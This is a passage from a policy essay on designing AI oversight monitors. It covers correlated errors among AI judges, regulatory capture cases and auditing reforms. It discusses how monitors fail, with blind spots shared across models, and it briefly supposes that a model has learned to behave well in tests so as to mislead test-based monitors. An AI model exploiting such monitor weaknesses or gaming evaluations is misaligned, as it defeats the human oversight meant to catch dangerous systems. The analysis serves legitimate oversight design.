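All of these figures assume that the monitors are independent. If they are, requiring two out of three to agree beats a single monitor on both counts. Downer traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 von Neumann proposed feeding the same information to several machines and accepting the answer most of them gave.

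If a fifth of false alarms and a fifth of missed dangers come from causes the monitors share, letting any one monitor act gives about a 0.12 chance of a wrongful stop and a 0.02 chance of leaving a real danger running. Requiring two to agree lowers the first to about 0.015 and raises the second to about 0.038. When errors are independent, requiring agreement makes it 28 times as likely that a real danger stays in use. Here it makes that less than twice as likely, because the monitors miss many of the same dangers under either rule. Overlapping errors therefore weaken the case for adding monitors but strengthen the case for requiring them to agree before they stop a system.

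Investigations and shutdowns need different rules. A false alarm takes up a few days of investigators' time if a single monitor can only raise an alarm, but it could leave a hospital without its software if that monitor can also switch systems off. It makes sense to let one body start an investigation and to require two for a shutdown, which a threshold scheme could enforce cryptographically. However, the arithmetic doesn't account for time, and in a fast-moving emergency the second signature could come too late.

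Splitting the three powers between three agencies can make abuse harder, but unlike having three complete monitors, it provides no backup. Suppose one agency sees a danger, another judges it and a third stops it, and each does its job properly nine times in ten. All three succeed only 73 percent of the time, so the system fails to stop a danger 27 percent of the time, the same rate as when three monitors must be unanimous. Longer chains fail more often. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time, which succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

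Adding monitors also adds a risk, because every extra copy of the data is another copy to steal. If each copy has a 3 percent chance of leaking in a year, three copies have almost a 9 percent chance that at least one leaks. Downer makes a similar point with an imaginary aeroplane whose engines each have a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, but otherwise the plane can fly on a single engine. With two engines it has a 2.8 percent chance of disaster, and with four it has a 3.9 percent chance, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of every engine failing.

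Somebody also has to collect the information and count the monitors' votes. If three monitors all receive their reports through one government portal and the portal loses a report, none of them will see it. Downer finds the same problem in aircraft, where the mechanism that switches between backups can be a single point of failure. Giving that mechanism a backup doesn't solve the problem, since something would have to switch between the two.

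### When would abuse cancel the safety?

A monitor might prevent a disaster, or the government might use it to persecute people. A simple way to compare these is to multiply each harm by its probability. The monitor is worth having if:

(q₀ − q₁)L > aA

- q₀ is the chance of an AI disaster over some period, say ten years, without the monitor.
- q₁ is the chance of that disaster with the monitor.
- L is the loss the disaster would cause.
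- a is the chance that the monitor, or the government above it, seriously abuses its powers in the same ten years.
- A is the harm that the abuse would cause.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 billion and has a 2 percent chance of happening without a monitor. If the monitor catches nine dangers in ten, and somebody acts each time, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. That reduces the expected loss by 0.018 × $1,000 billion, or $18 billion. If the monitor also brings a 5 percent chance of abuse that would do $200 billion of harm, the expected harm from abuse is $10 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $8 billion. At a 9 percent chance of abuse, the monitor would only break even, and above that its expected harm would exceed its benefit.

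None of these inputs is known, and a is probably the hardest to estimate. A fuller version of the condition would also add the harm from leaks and wrongful stops, and the cost of staff, to the right side. If the abuse would be as bad as the disaster, as a permanent tyranny might be, then L and A cancel out, and the monitor is worth having only if it is more likely to prevent the disaster than to be used for that abuse.

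By the same calculation, if a fifth of misses share a cause, adding a second monitor cuts the chance that nobody notices a danger from 0.10 to 0.0264. In the example above, this saves about $1.5 billion on top of the $18 billion saved by the first. A third monitor would save only about $0.1 billion more.

But the second monitor could also watch the first. If this reduced the chance of abuse from 5 to 4 percent, it would save $2 billion, more than the second monitor saves by catching dangerous AI systems. If the second monitor were another agency under the same president with a copy of the same data, it might raise the chance of abuse to 6 percent, and the country would be better off without it. On these numbers, who the second monitor answers to matters more than how well it tests.

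### Do extra agencies stay careful?

The classic defence of overlapping government agencies is political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). It opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The rudder had a fault, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that government reformers who removed every duplicate office for efficiency were removing this kind of protection.

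Building on von Neumann, Landau argued that each backup an organisation adds cuts the risk of failure by the same proportion. This is true only if failures are independent. When they have common causes, adding backups soon stops reducing the risk. Landau's second argument holds up better in that case. He wrote that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million on average. It became obvious that this price was too high only when SpaceX offered launches for less than $100 million. Likewise, if one AI monitor approves a model, a different verdict from a second monitor would give people a reason to look again, even if the two shared many blind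 spots.

Landau's arithmetic treats agencies like machine parts, which work the same whether or not there is a spare. Ting (2003) objects in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work on redundancy took agencies' actions as given. In his game-theoretic model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politician who decides how many of them to have.

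After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan explained how more guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in AI oversight.

The first problem, which he called common-mode error, is that every new guard is also a possible insider who could let attackers past all the others. Suppose one employee in a thousand would sell secrets. An AI monitor with 200 staff then has an 18 percent chance of employing at least one such person. With three monitors of that size, the chance that at least one of them does is 45 percent.

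Adding a second monitor can also encourage shirking, since a regulator might skim a report that it knows another regulator will read. If a fifth of misses share a cause, two monitors that each miss 27 percent of dangers are together no better than one careful monitor that misses 10 percent. A weak second body can also undo the work of a strong one, as lenient state bank examiners did when they took turns with federal examiners.

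Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. With two monitors checking its work, a lab might release a model it would otherwise have held back. On the same numbers, labs would have to release almost four times as many dangerous models to cancel the second monitor's benefit. That seems unlikely, but smaller increases would still reduce the benefit.

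These mechanisms could operate, but that doesn't show that they usually outweigh the benefits. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn accepts Sagan's concerns and adds others, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. But he replies that the argument proves only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit.

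### Would monitors that use AI make the same mistakes?

No agency could hire enough people to read millions of logs, so monitors will probably use AI models to do much of the work. Errors shared by those models could then lead two monitors to make the same mistakes, even if the monitors have separate buildings, budgets and directors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Monitors that each buy the best model available may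 therefore end up with very similar ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. A monitor that marks a lab's model using a similar model could therefore be too lenient.

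A panel of many models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

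9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones, and at that level of correlation an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 percent of the time, and overall it did no better than its best member. People often disagree about sentences like these, so "wrong" here partly means out of step with the majority. But by the same calculation, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, which is some reason to keep people involved in judging.

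Models also fail together in mathematics, where the answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems in a well-known set, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The shared failures amount to just 17 problems, so the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 percent. Even so, an official who compared monitors two at a time would probably underestimate how often all of them fail at once.

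The obvious remedy, making each monitor use a model from a different company, helped surprisingly little in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). Pairs of open-weight models judged the same claims, and simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

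Their formula explains why. If two monitors miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each monitor has a miss rate of 0.10, the probability that both miss is 0.042 at a correlation of 0.36 and 0.033 at a correlation of 0.26. Halving both miss rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 0.020, so improving the monitors' accuracy does more than choosing models from different families. Both correlations are higher than the roughly 0.18 implied by the earlier assumption that a fifth of misses share a cause. At the measured levels, a second monitor would make a missed danger about two and a half to three times less likely, instead of nearly four.

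Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives both models two claims that can't both be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made an error together. Officials could slip such pairs into the material that two AI monitors review. The test would miss cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that shared mistake looks just like a correct answer.

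Two models can agree confidently and still both be wrong. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a GPT model and several Claude models shared wrong answers to hard science questions and were often confident about them. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong.

Giving monitors different kinds of evidence may work better than giving them different models. Downer calls this functional diversity. US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings taken from landmarks, and an aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar or GPS. One AI monitor could likewise rely on test results, another on computing records and a third on reports from users. They would still miss some of the same problems, but a model that had learned to behave well in tests would directly mislead only the one that relies on tests.

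### One certificate and many regulators

Aviation has many national regulators, but they rely heavily on one another. The authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the detailed work of certifying a new aircraft, and other countries usually validate its certificate without repeating all the tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was that authority for Boeing's 737 MAX, which it certified on 8 March 2017.

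On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. It had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. According to Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019), many 737 MAX pilots had not known that MCAS existed. No country grounded the model, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing another 157 people.

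This time the regulators acted separately. Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019) reports that China was the first to ground the 737 MAX, on 11 March, while American officials were still saying there was "no basis" for doing so. By 12 March a number of other countries had closed their airspace to it, and Canada and the United States were the main holdouts. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, had said he wouldn't hesitate to fly on one, but Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* reports that he changed course on 13 March because of new data. According to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019), the data showed that the two flights had moved up and down in a similar way before crashing. The United States grounded the aircraft later that day. By 18 March all 387 were out of service, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737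 MAX aircraft has been grounded since*.

Before the second crash, the world's many regulators provided little more protection than one, because they relied on the same certificate. Their separate powers to ground the aircraft were more useful. China could act without persuading the FAA, and a mistaken order would have disrupted flights in China without grounding the aircraft everywhere else. Acting first doesn't prove that China judged the evidence better, since Canada waited for data that pointed to a common problem. But the FAA, which had approved the design, was the last of the three to ground the aircraft.

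The same division could appear in AI. If governments accept an American monitor's tests of American models, they will miss whatever those tests miss, though each could still block a model within its own borders. A regulator provides a real second check only if it forms its own view. Downer describes how European authorities did this when certifying Boeing's 747-400. Their rules about keeping backup wiring separate were worded identically to the American ones, but they read them more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process, and the aircraft now exists in two versions.

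## Is a sole monitor easier for industry to capture?

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the checking. American law lets the agency delegate this work to the manufacturer's employees, partly because it has too few engineers who know each new aircraft. An AI monitor would have the same difficulty, since the people who best understand a new model are usually the people who built it.

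A monitor that relies on a company's experts can be captured without bribery. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of big technology companies, describes several other routes to capture, with examples from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies can pay staff to follow every draft rule and sit on every committee, which consumer groups can rarely afford. Companies can also fund politicians, who then call the agency on their behalf.

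An agency that needs experts often has to hire them from the industry and pays less than the industry does, so its staff also have a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might later hire them. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. As commissioner he had promoted follow-on versions of biological medicines, which Pfizer makes. These cheaper versions also help patients, so promoting them doesn't show that he did Pfizer a favour, but outsiders have no way to tell whether he did.

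The FDA also depends on the industry's money. By one 2022 estimate, fees from drug companies and other applicants pay for 65 percent of its work. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines.

An official who comes to share the industry's outlook is harder to spot than one who takes gifts. After several years of friendly meetings, an official may worry more about delaying a useful product than about a harm that hasn't happened yet. Rules against gifts don't prevent this change of mind, because nobody paid for it.

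Any of this can happen to one regulator or to five.

### What industries want from regulators

The classic account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. The public loses more than the industry gains, but the loss is spread across many people. In Stigler's example, limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each in a country of about 200 million people. That was too little for most people to study the policy, let alone campaign against it.

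An industry often prefers that the state keep out new rivals rather than pay it a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (trucks mostly took short hauls) and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began licensing occupations such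 as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which he called "not robust".

Stigler's evidence from trucking and barbering is thin support for a claim about what happens "as a rule". It shows that industries can bend rules in their favour, but not how often they succeed. An essay in ProMarket marking the fiftieth anniversary of his article admires it but lists overclaiming as its most notable weakness.

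His account of who wins does fit frontier AI uncomfortably well. He conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in getting the laws it wants, because fewer firms can leave the lobbying to others. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. They might fight a monitor, or they might welcome one whose requirements a start-up could never afford. (The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by giving larger developers more duties.)

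Stigler thought lecturing commissioners about the public interest was pointless. He wrote that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry. Later economists tried to work out what form such a reward would have to take.

### When the supervisor can take a bribe

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as a legislature, wants to know something about an agent, such as a company, but lacks the time or skill to find out, so it hires a supervisor.

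1. The agent knows something that it would rather the principal did not learn.
2. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of it and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot invent it.
3. If the supervisor finds proof, the agent can offer a side payment for silence.
4. The principal knows this could happen, and sets the supervisor's reward in advance so that honesty pays better.

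A supervisor that reports finding nothing may be honest or may have been captured by industry. The same is true of an AI monitor. When its testers miss a dangerous capability, the result alone doesn't show whether they were unlucky or went easy on the developer.

In simplified form, the supervisor reports honestly if:

s ≥ kB

Here s is the reward for reporting the proof, and B is what silence is worth to the agent. The factor k is what each dollar the agent spends on the side payment is worth to the supervisor. It is below 1 because the agent has to disguise the payment, perhaps as a consulting contract or a well-paid job three years later.

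Suppose a lab would gain $100 million if an official at the monitor kept quiet about a flaw, and 40 cents of each dollar the lab spends to buy that silence reaches the official. The reward for honesty would have to be at least $40 million, which no government is going to pay a civil servant. The government could instead reduce the share that reaches the official, for instance by restricting jobs after office, or reduce the lab's gain from silence. Tirole found that a principal (here, the government) will accept some inefficiency in how it manages the agent (the lab) so that the agent has less to gain from hiding information. A government could, for example, license an AI release in stages, so that no single decision was worth $100 million.

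Heavier fines discourage a lab from breaking the rules, but they also give it more reason to bribe the inspector. If an honest report would cost the lab $300 million instead of $100 million, the lab can offer three times as much to prevent it, and the reward for honesty has to rise to $120 million.

The model treats capture as a transaction, but real officials seldom name a price, and much of capture comes from friendship and habit. The model describes the influence of job offers well, but it is a poor description of capture that happens because officials and industry share an outlook.

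### Why two regulators can be cheaper to keep honest

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, extend this line of work to several regulators, each of whom may be willing to collude. They show that dividing the tasks and means of monitoring among regulators can reduce each one's freedom to collude, because a regulator who has only part of the information has trouble judging how much silence is worth to the firm.

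Suppose one regulator checks a lab's model for biological dangers, another checks its security, and the biology regulator finds a flaw. If the security regulator has found nothing, hiding the biology flaw saves the lab $100 million. If the security regulator has also found a problem and reports it, the release will be delayed anyway, so hiding the biology flaw saves only $20 million.

The biology regulator doesn't know which is true, so the most it can ask for and be certain the lab will accept is $20 million, of which it would enjoy $8 million. A reward of $8 million for each regulator, or $16 million in total, would keep both honest. A sole monitor that knew everything could ask for the full $100 million, so keeping it honest would take a reward of $40 million.

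The result depends on officials making what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the company accepts whatever its circumstances. A bolder official might gamble by asking for more. If there is a 50% chance that the security regulator has found nothing, asking for $100 million brings in $50 million on average, which is more than a certain $20 million. An official might still prefer a safe offer, since a company that refuses a corrupt offer can report it.

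The advantage also disappears if the regulators share their findings before approaching the company, because together they know what a sole monitor would know. That conflicts with the earlier case for sharing reports. The agencies could resolve this conflict by each filing its findings in a record it can't later change before discussing them with the other.

Dividing oversight also has drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that two regulators reduce the profit a firm makes from its private information but make the overall outcome less efficient than a single regulator would.

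Regulators' powers matter at least as much as their number, and three regulators can be much harder or much easier to capture than one. Suppose each regulator has a 20 percent chance of being captured by industry. If a company can choose which of three regulators approves its model, it needs only one to be captured, and the chance of that is 49 percent. If any of the three can block the model, the company needs all of them to be captured, and the chance of that is 0.8 percent if the captures are independent. It rises to about 4.4 percent if a fifth of captures have a shared cause, such as a president who wants all three to go easy on the same donor.

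### Collecting royalties and inspecting rigs

The Minerals Management Service is probably the best-known American example of a captured regulator. From 1982 it leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected about $13 billion a year in royalties and other payments, and enforced safety rules on the rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

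In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that nearly a third of the staff of one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. A 2010 report on the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, described inspectors going on industry hunting and fishing trips. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company.

But these scandals don't explain the blowout very well. The gifts went to royalty staff in Colorado and to inspectors in one district, and much of the conduct was several years old. The presidential commission on the spill put most of the blame on poor management at BP and its contractors. It also said the agency was short of money and expertise and had never required the pressure test that the crew misread before the explosion. A 2010 departmental review counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in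 the Gulf. The agency relied for many technical standards on the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's lobby group.

The agency was the only body overseeing the well, though it shared responsibility for the rig with the Coast Guard. A second well regulator with better engineers might have insisted on the test. The more obvious fault was giving one agency the jobs of earning money from drilling and slowing it down for safety. Britain had already separated the two jobs after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, moving offshore safety from the energy department to its general workplace safety regulator.

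The United States did something similar after 2010, dividing the agency into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety, all within the Interior Department. This removed the conflict between the jobs, but each office still does its job alone, so no second office checks safety. An AI monitor that also had to promote the national AI industry would have the same kind of conflict as the old agency.

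### Leaked inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Its inspectors examine a sample of each large firm's audits, and the firm isn't supposed to know far in advance which ones.

KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, had been getting poor results in inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection lists with him. Later lists came from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, had missed a promotion and was looking for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came out in 2017 after a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported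 it. American authorities charged six people in 2018, and the next year KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams.

Having a single inspector made KPMG's cheating easier, because there was only one list to steal. Suppose the firm had 1,000 audits and improved the 50 on the leaked list. A second inspector choosing 50 at random would have drawn only two or three of those. The firm would have looked much better to the first inspector than to the second, and the difference might have prompted someone to investigate.

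The PCAOB could have got most of that benefit on its own by drawing part of the sample at random at the last minute. The deeper fault was that people with access to the list wanted jobs at the firm. The SEC supervised the PCAOB, but that didn't prevent the leak. For an AI monitor, the equivalent of the inspection list is a set of secret test questions. The monitor could easily cut off an employee's access to them on the day that person starts talking to a lab about a job.

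### A regulator that went after the critics

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began publishing reports of suspicious accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded in February with a two-month ban on new short positions in Wirecard's shares, which are bets that the price will fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint accusing two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers of market manipulation.

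In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists that September.

Germany had divided up the supervision of Wirecard, so the failure cannot be blamed on one all-powerful regulator. Each body involved could assume that another was checking the money. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent as a technology company. A private panel with about 15 staff did the first review of listed companies' accounts, and BaFin had asked it to look at Wirecard in February 2019. The private auditor EY had approved the accounts for years, and the European Securities and Markets Authority had endorsed the short-selling ban.

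Germany responded by centralising oversight in a 2021 law that abolished the panel's role and gave BaFin direct power to examine listed companies' accounts. That closes the gap, but BaFin will do more harm if it misjudges a company again.

There is no sign that Wirecard bribed BaFin into the ban. It is more likely that officials shared the company's view that foreign speculators were attacking a German success story. The European authority's review in November 2020 criticised BaFin's independence, including how closely it reported to the finance ministry.

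BaFin's position as sole regulator mattered in a narrower way, because it used powers that nobody else in Germany held to frighten off the outsiders who were doing the checking. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model public hearings where watchdog groups can challenge a rule proposed by a regulator who may identify with the industry. The value of the hearings depends on how effective the watchdogs are, and a regulator that can have them prosecuted can make them much less effective. An AI monitor should have no say over whether researchers or journalists may publish evidence that it missed something.

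### How state auditors protect their independence

Most countries have a single national auditor, which checks how the government spends money. These offices have long dealt with the problem of being the only auditor while depending on the people they audit. Their international association, INTOSAI, set out its main answers in the Lima Declaration of 1977.

The Lima Declaration asks countries to write the auditor's independence into the constitution, including the procedure for removing its members. If necessary, the auditor should be able to ask the legislature directly for money, so that the finance ministry can't withhold its funding. It should have access to all the records it needs. INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 added detail in eight principles. The head should have a secure term and legal immunity for normal work. The office should choose what to audit, decide what its reports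 contain and when to publish them, and check whether anyone acted on them. Auditors should play no part in managing the bodies they audit and should avoid close relationships with them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) follows much of this. When the post of its head, the Comptroller General, falls vacant, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates. The president nominates someone, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The Comptroller General is limited to one 15-year term, which is longer than any president can serve, and so has no reappointment to seek. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for listed reasons such as neglect of duty or permanent disability.

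An American AI monitor could not combine the GAO's protections with the power to stop models. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General may not carry out executive functions because Congress can remove him. A monitor with the GAO's protections could inspect and assess models, but the executive branch would have to order any shutdown, and the president's power to remove officials there creates other problems.

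Another difference is that state auditors mainly check government bodies, while an AI monitor would mainly check companies. INTOSAI's rules mainly protect auditors from government interference. They give less protection against the influence of companies that can offer an examiner several times their current salary.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors of private companies honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth could expect to lose the client.

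Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described what happened when the state tried something else in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a friendly one.
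- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, about a fifth of them, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the economists' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The regulator achieved this moderate reduction without tightening any limit.

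Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Because the reforms took effect together, the experiment can't show precisely how much each one contributed. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015.

In the experiment, one regulator oversaw the plants in both groups, and many auditors already competed for work under the old system. Competition made matters worse because auditors were competing to please the plants. Having one public body decide who audited whom and who got paid helped. A corrupt regulator could still rig the draw that assigns auditors to plants, which is a good reason to hold it in public.

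### Who chooses and pays for AI's examiners?

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to hire their own outside auditors or verifiers, much as in Gujarat before the reform. The government would license the verifiers, which can keep out incompetent ones, but Gujarat's auditors were also approved by the state. The bill would need only a small change to have auditors and verifiers assigned at random and paid centrally.

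The auditing scheme used in Gujarat would work less smoothly for AI, which has only a few large developers and few people who can test their models. If there were only three verifiers, a lab would soon know all of them well. Repeat checks also catch less when there is less to check. Suppose a second team repeats a fifth of all tests at random, and a repeat always exposes a false result. An auditor who faked ten results would have an 89 percent chance of getting caught, but one who faked only the four results that mattered most would have a 59 percent chance. Raising that to 90 percent would require repeating about 44 percent of the tests.

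Most American plans in 2026 have instead used FINRA as a model. The Cato Institute describes how FINRA and its predecessors relied on people in the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders. The appeal is money and speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that private labs hire at market rates, and that member fees could pay for evaluators without a yearly wait for Congress.

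FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, so if they all paid equally, each would provide about 0.03 percent of its budget. If five labs paid equally for an AI body, each would provide 20 percent, and if one threatened to leave, the body would take the threat seriously.

Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations compare the risk of industry capture to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of risky securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA guards against capture by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the specialists warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

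Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, offers the most detailed defence of the FINRA model. FINRA currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and he would keep a similar public majority. Labs would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company owned a seat. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, with minimum and maximum rates fixed by law. If the body failed to write a rule the government had asked for, the government could write its own. Thomas also expects labs to want their rivals inspected, because a rule that costs one lab a lot may cost another very little.

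The fixed charge, which resembles Gujarat's central fund, is an improvement because a company could not withhold it after a bad result. However, the companies paying it would include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI products as well as computing power. The AI Now Institute points to a related conflict in which an outside auditor may need to rent computers from the companies it is auditing.

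Thomas's method for choosing public governors looks weaker. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting public ones. He wants members whom the industry respects, but five of the ten industry governors could block anyone known for being tough. Rivalry between labs might not help much either, because they disagree about rules that hurt some more than others but would all benefit from a test that every model passes.

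People who reject the FINRA model disagree about whether industry or political control is the greater danger. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, thinks self-regulation could be part of AI oversight but never all of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Industry funding can protect a monitor from politicians but makes it dependent on industry, while public funding has the opposite effect. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the administration's draft order to create a self-regulatory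 body has stalled.

### Talent and access

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A monitor with 100 such engineers would need $100 million a year for salaries, and he doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. A public monitor paying ordinary salaries would probably employ early-career staff who expected to move to a lab. Banning such moves could leave the monitor without good staff, a risk the AI Now Institute says agencies face when they try to close the revolving door.

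The Council on Foreign Relations specialists want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service and rules on conflicts of interest. Labs could lend engineers to build shared testing tools. Thomas would also let labs lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. That is riskier, since the Minerals Management Service got many of its standards from the industry it regulated.

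Control over access can influence an evaluator more subtly than money. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to test a model has a reason not to embarrass the lab, which may invite someone else next time. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for independent audits that companies could not refuse. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for embedded independent reviewers immediately. They would see far more than visitors, but daily contact with the engineers could make them less willing to criticize the lab, so it would be sensible to move them between labs every year or two.

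### Separating standards, tools and tests

The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would deal with these conflicts by dividing the work into three, with separate money for each:

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards process independent of AI companies | Neutral sources only, with no AI company money |
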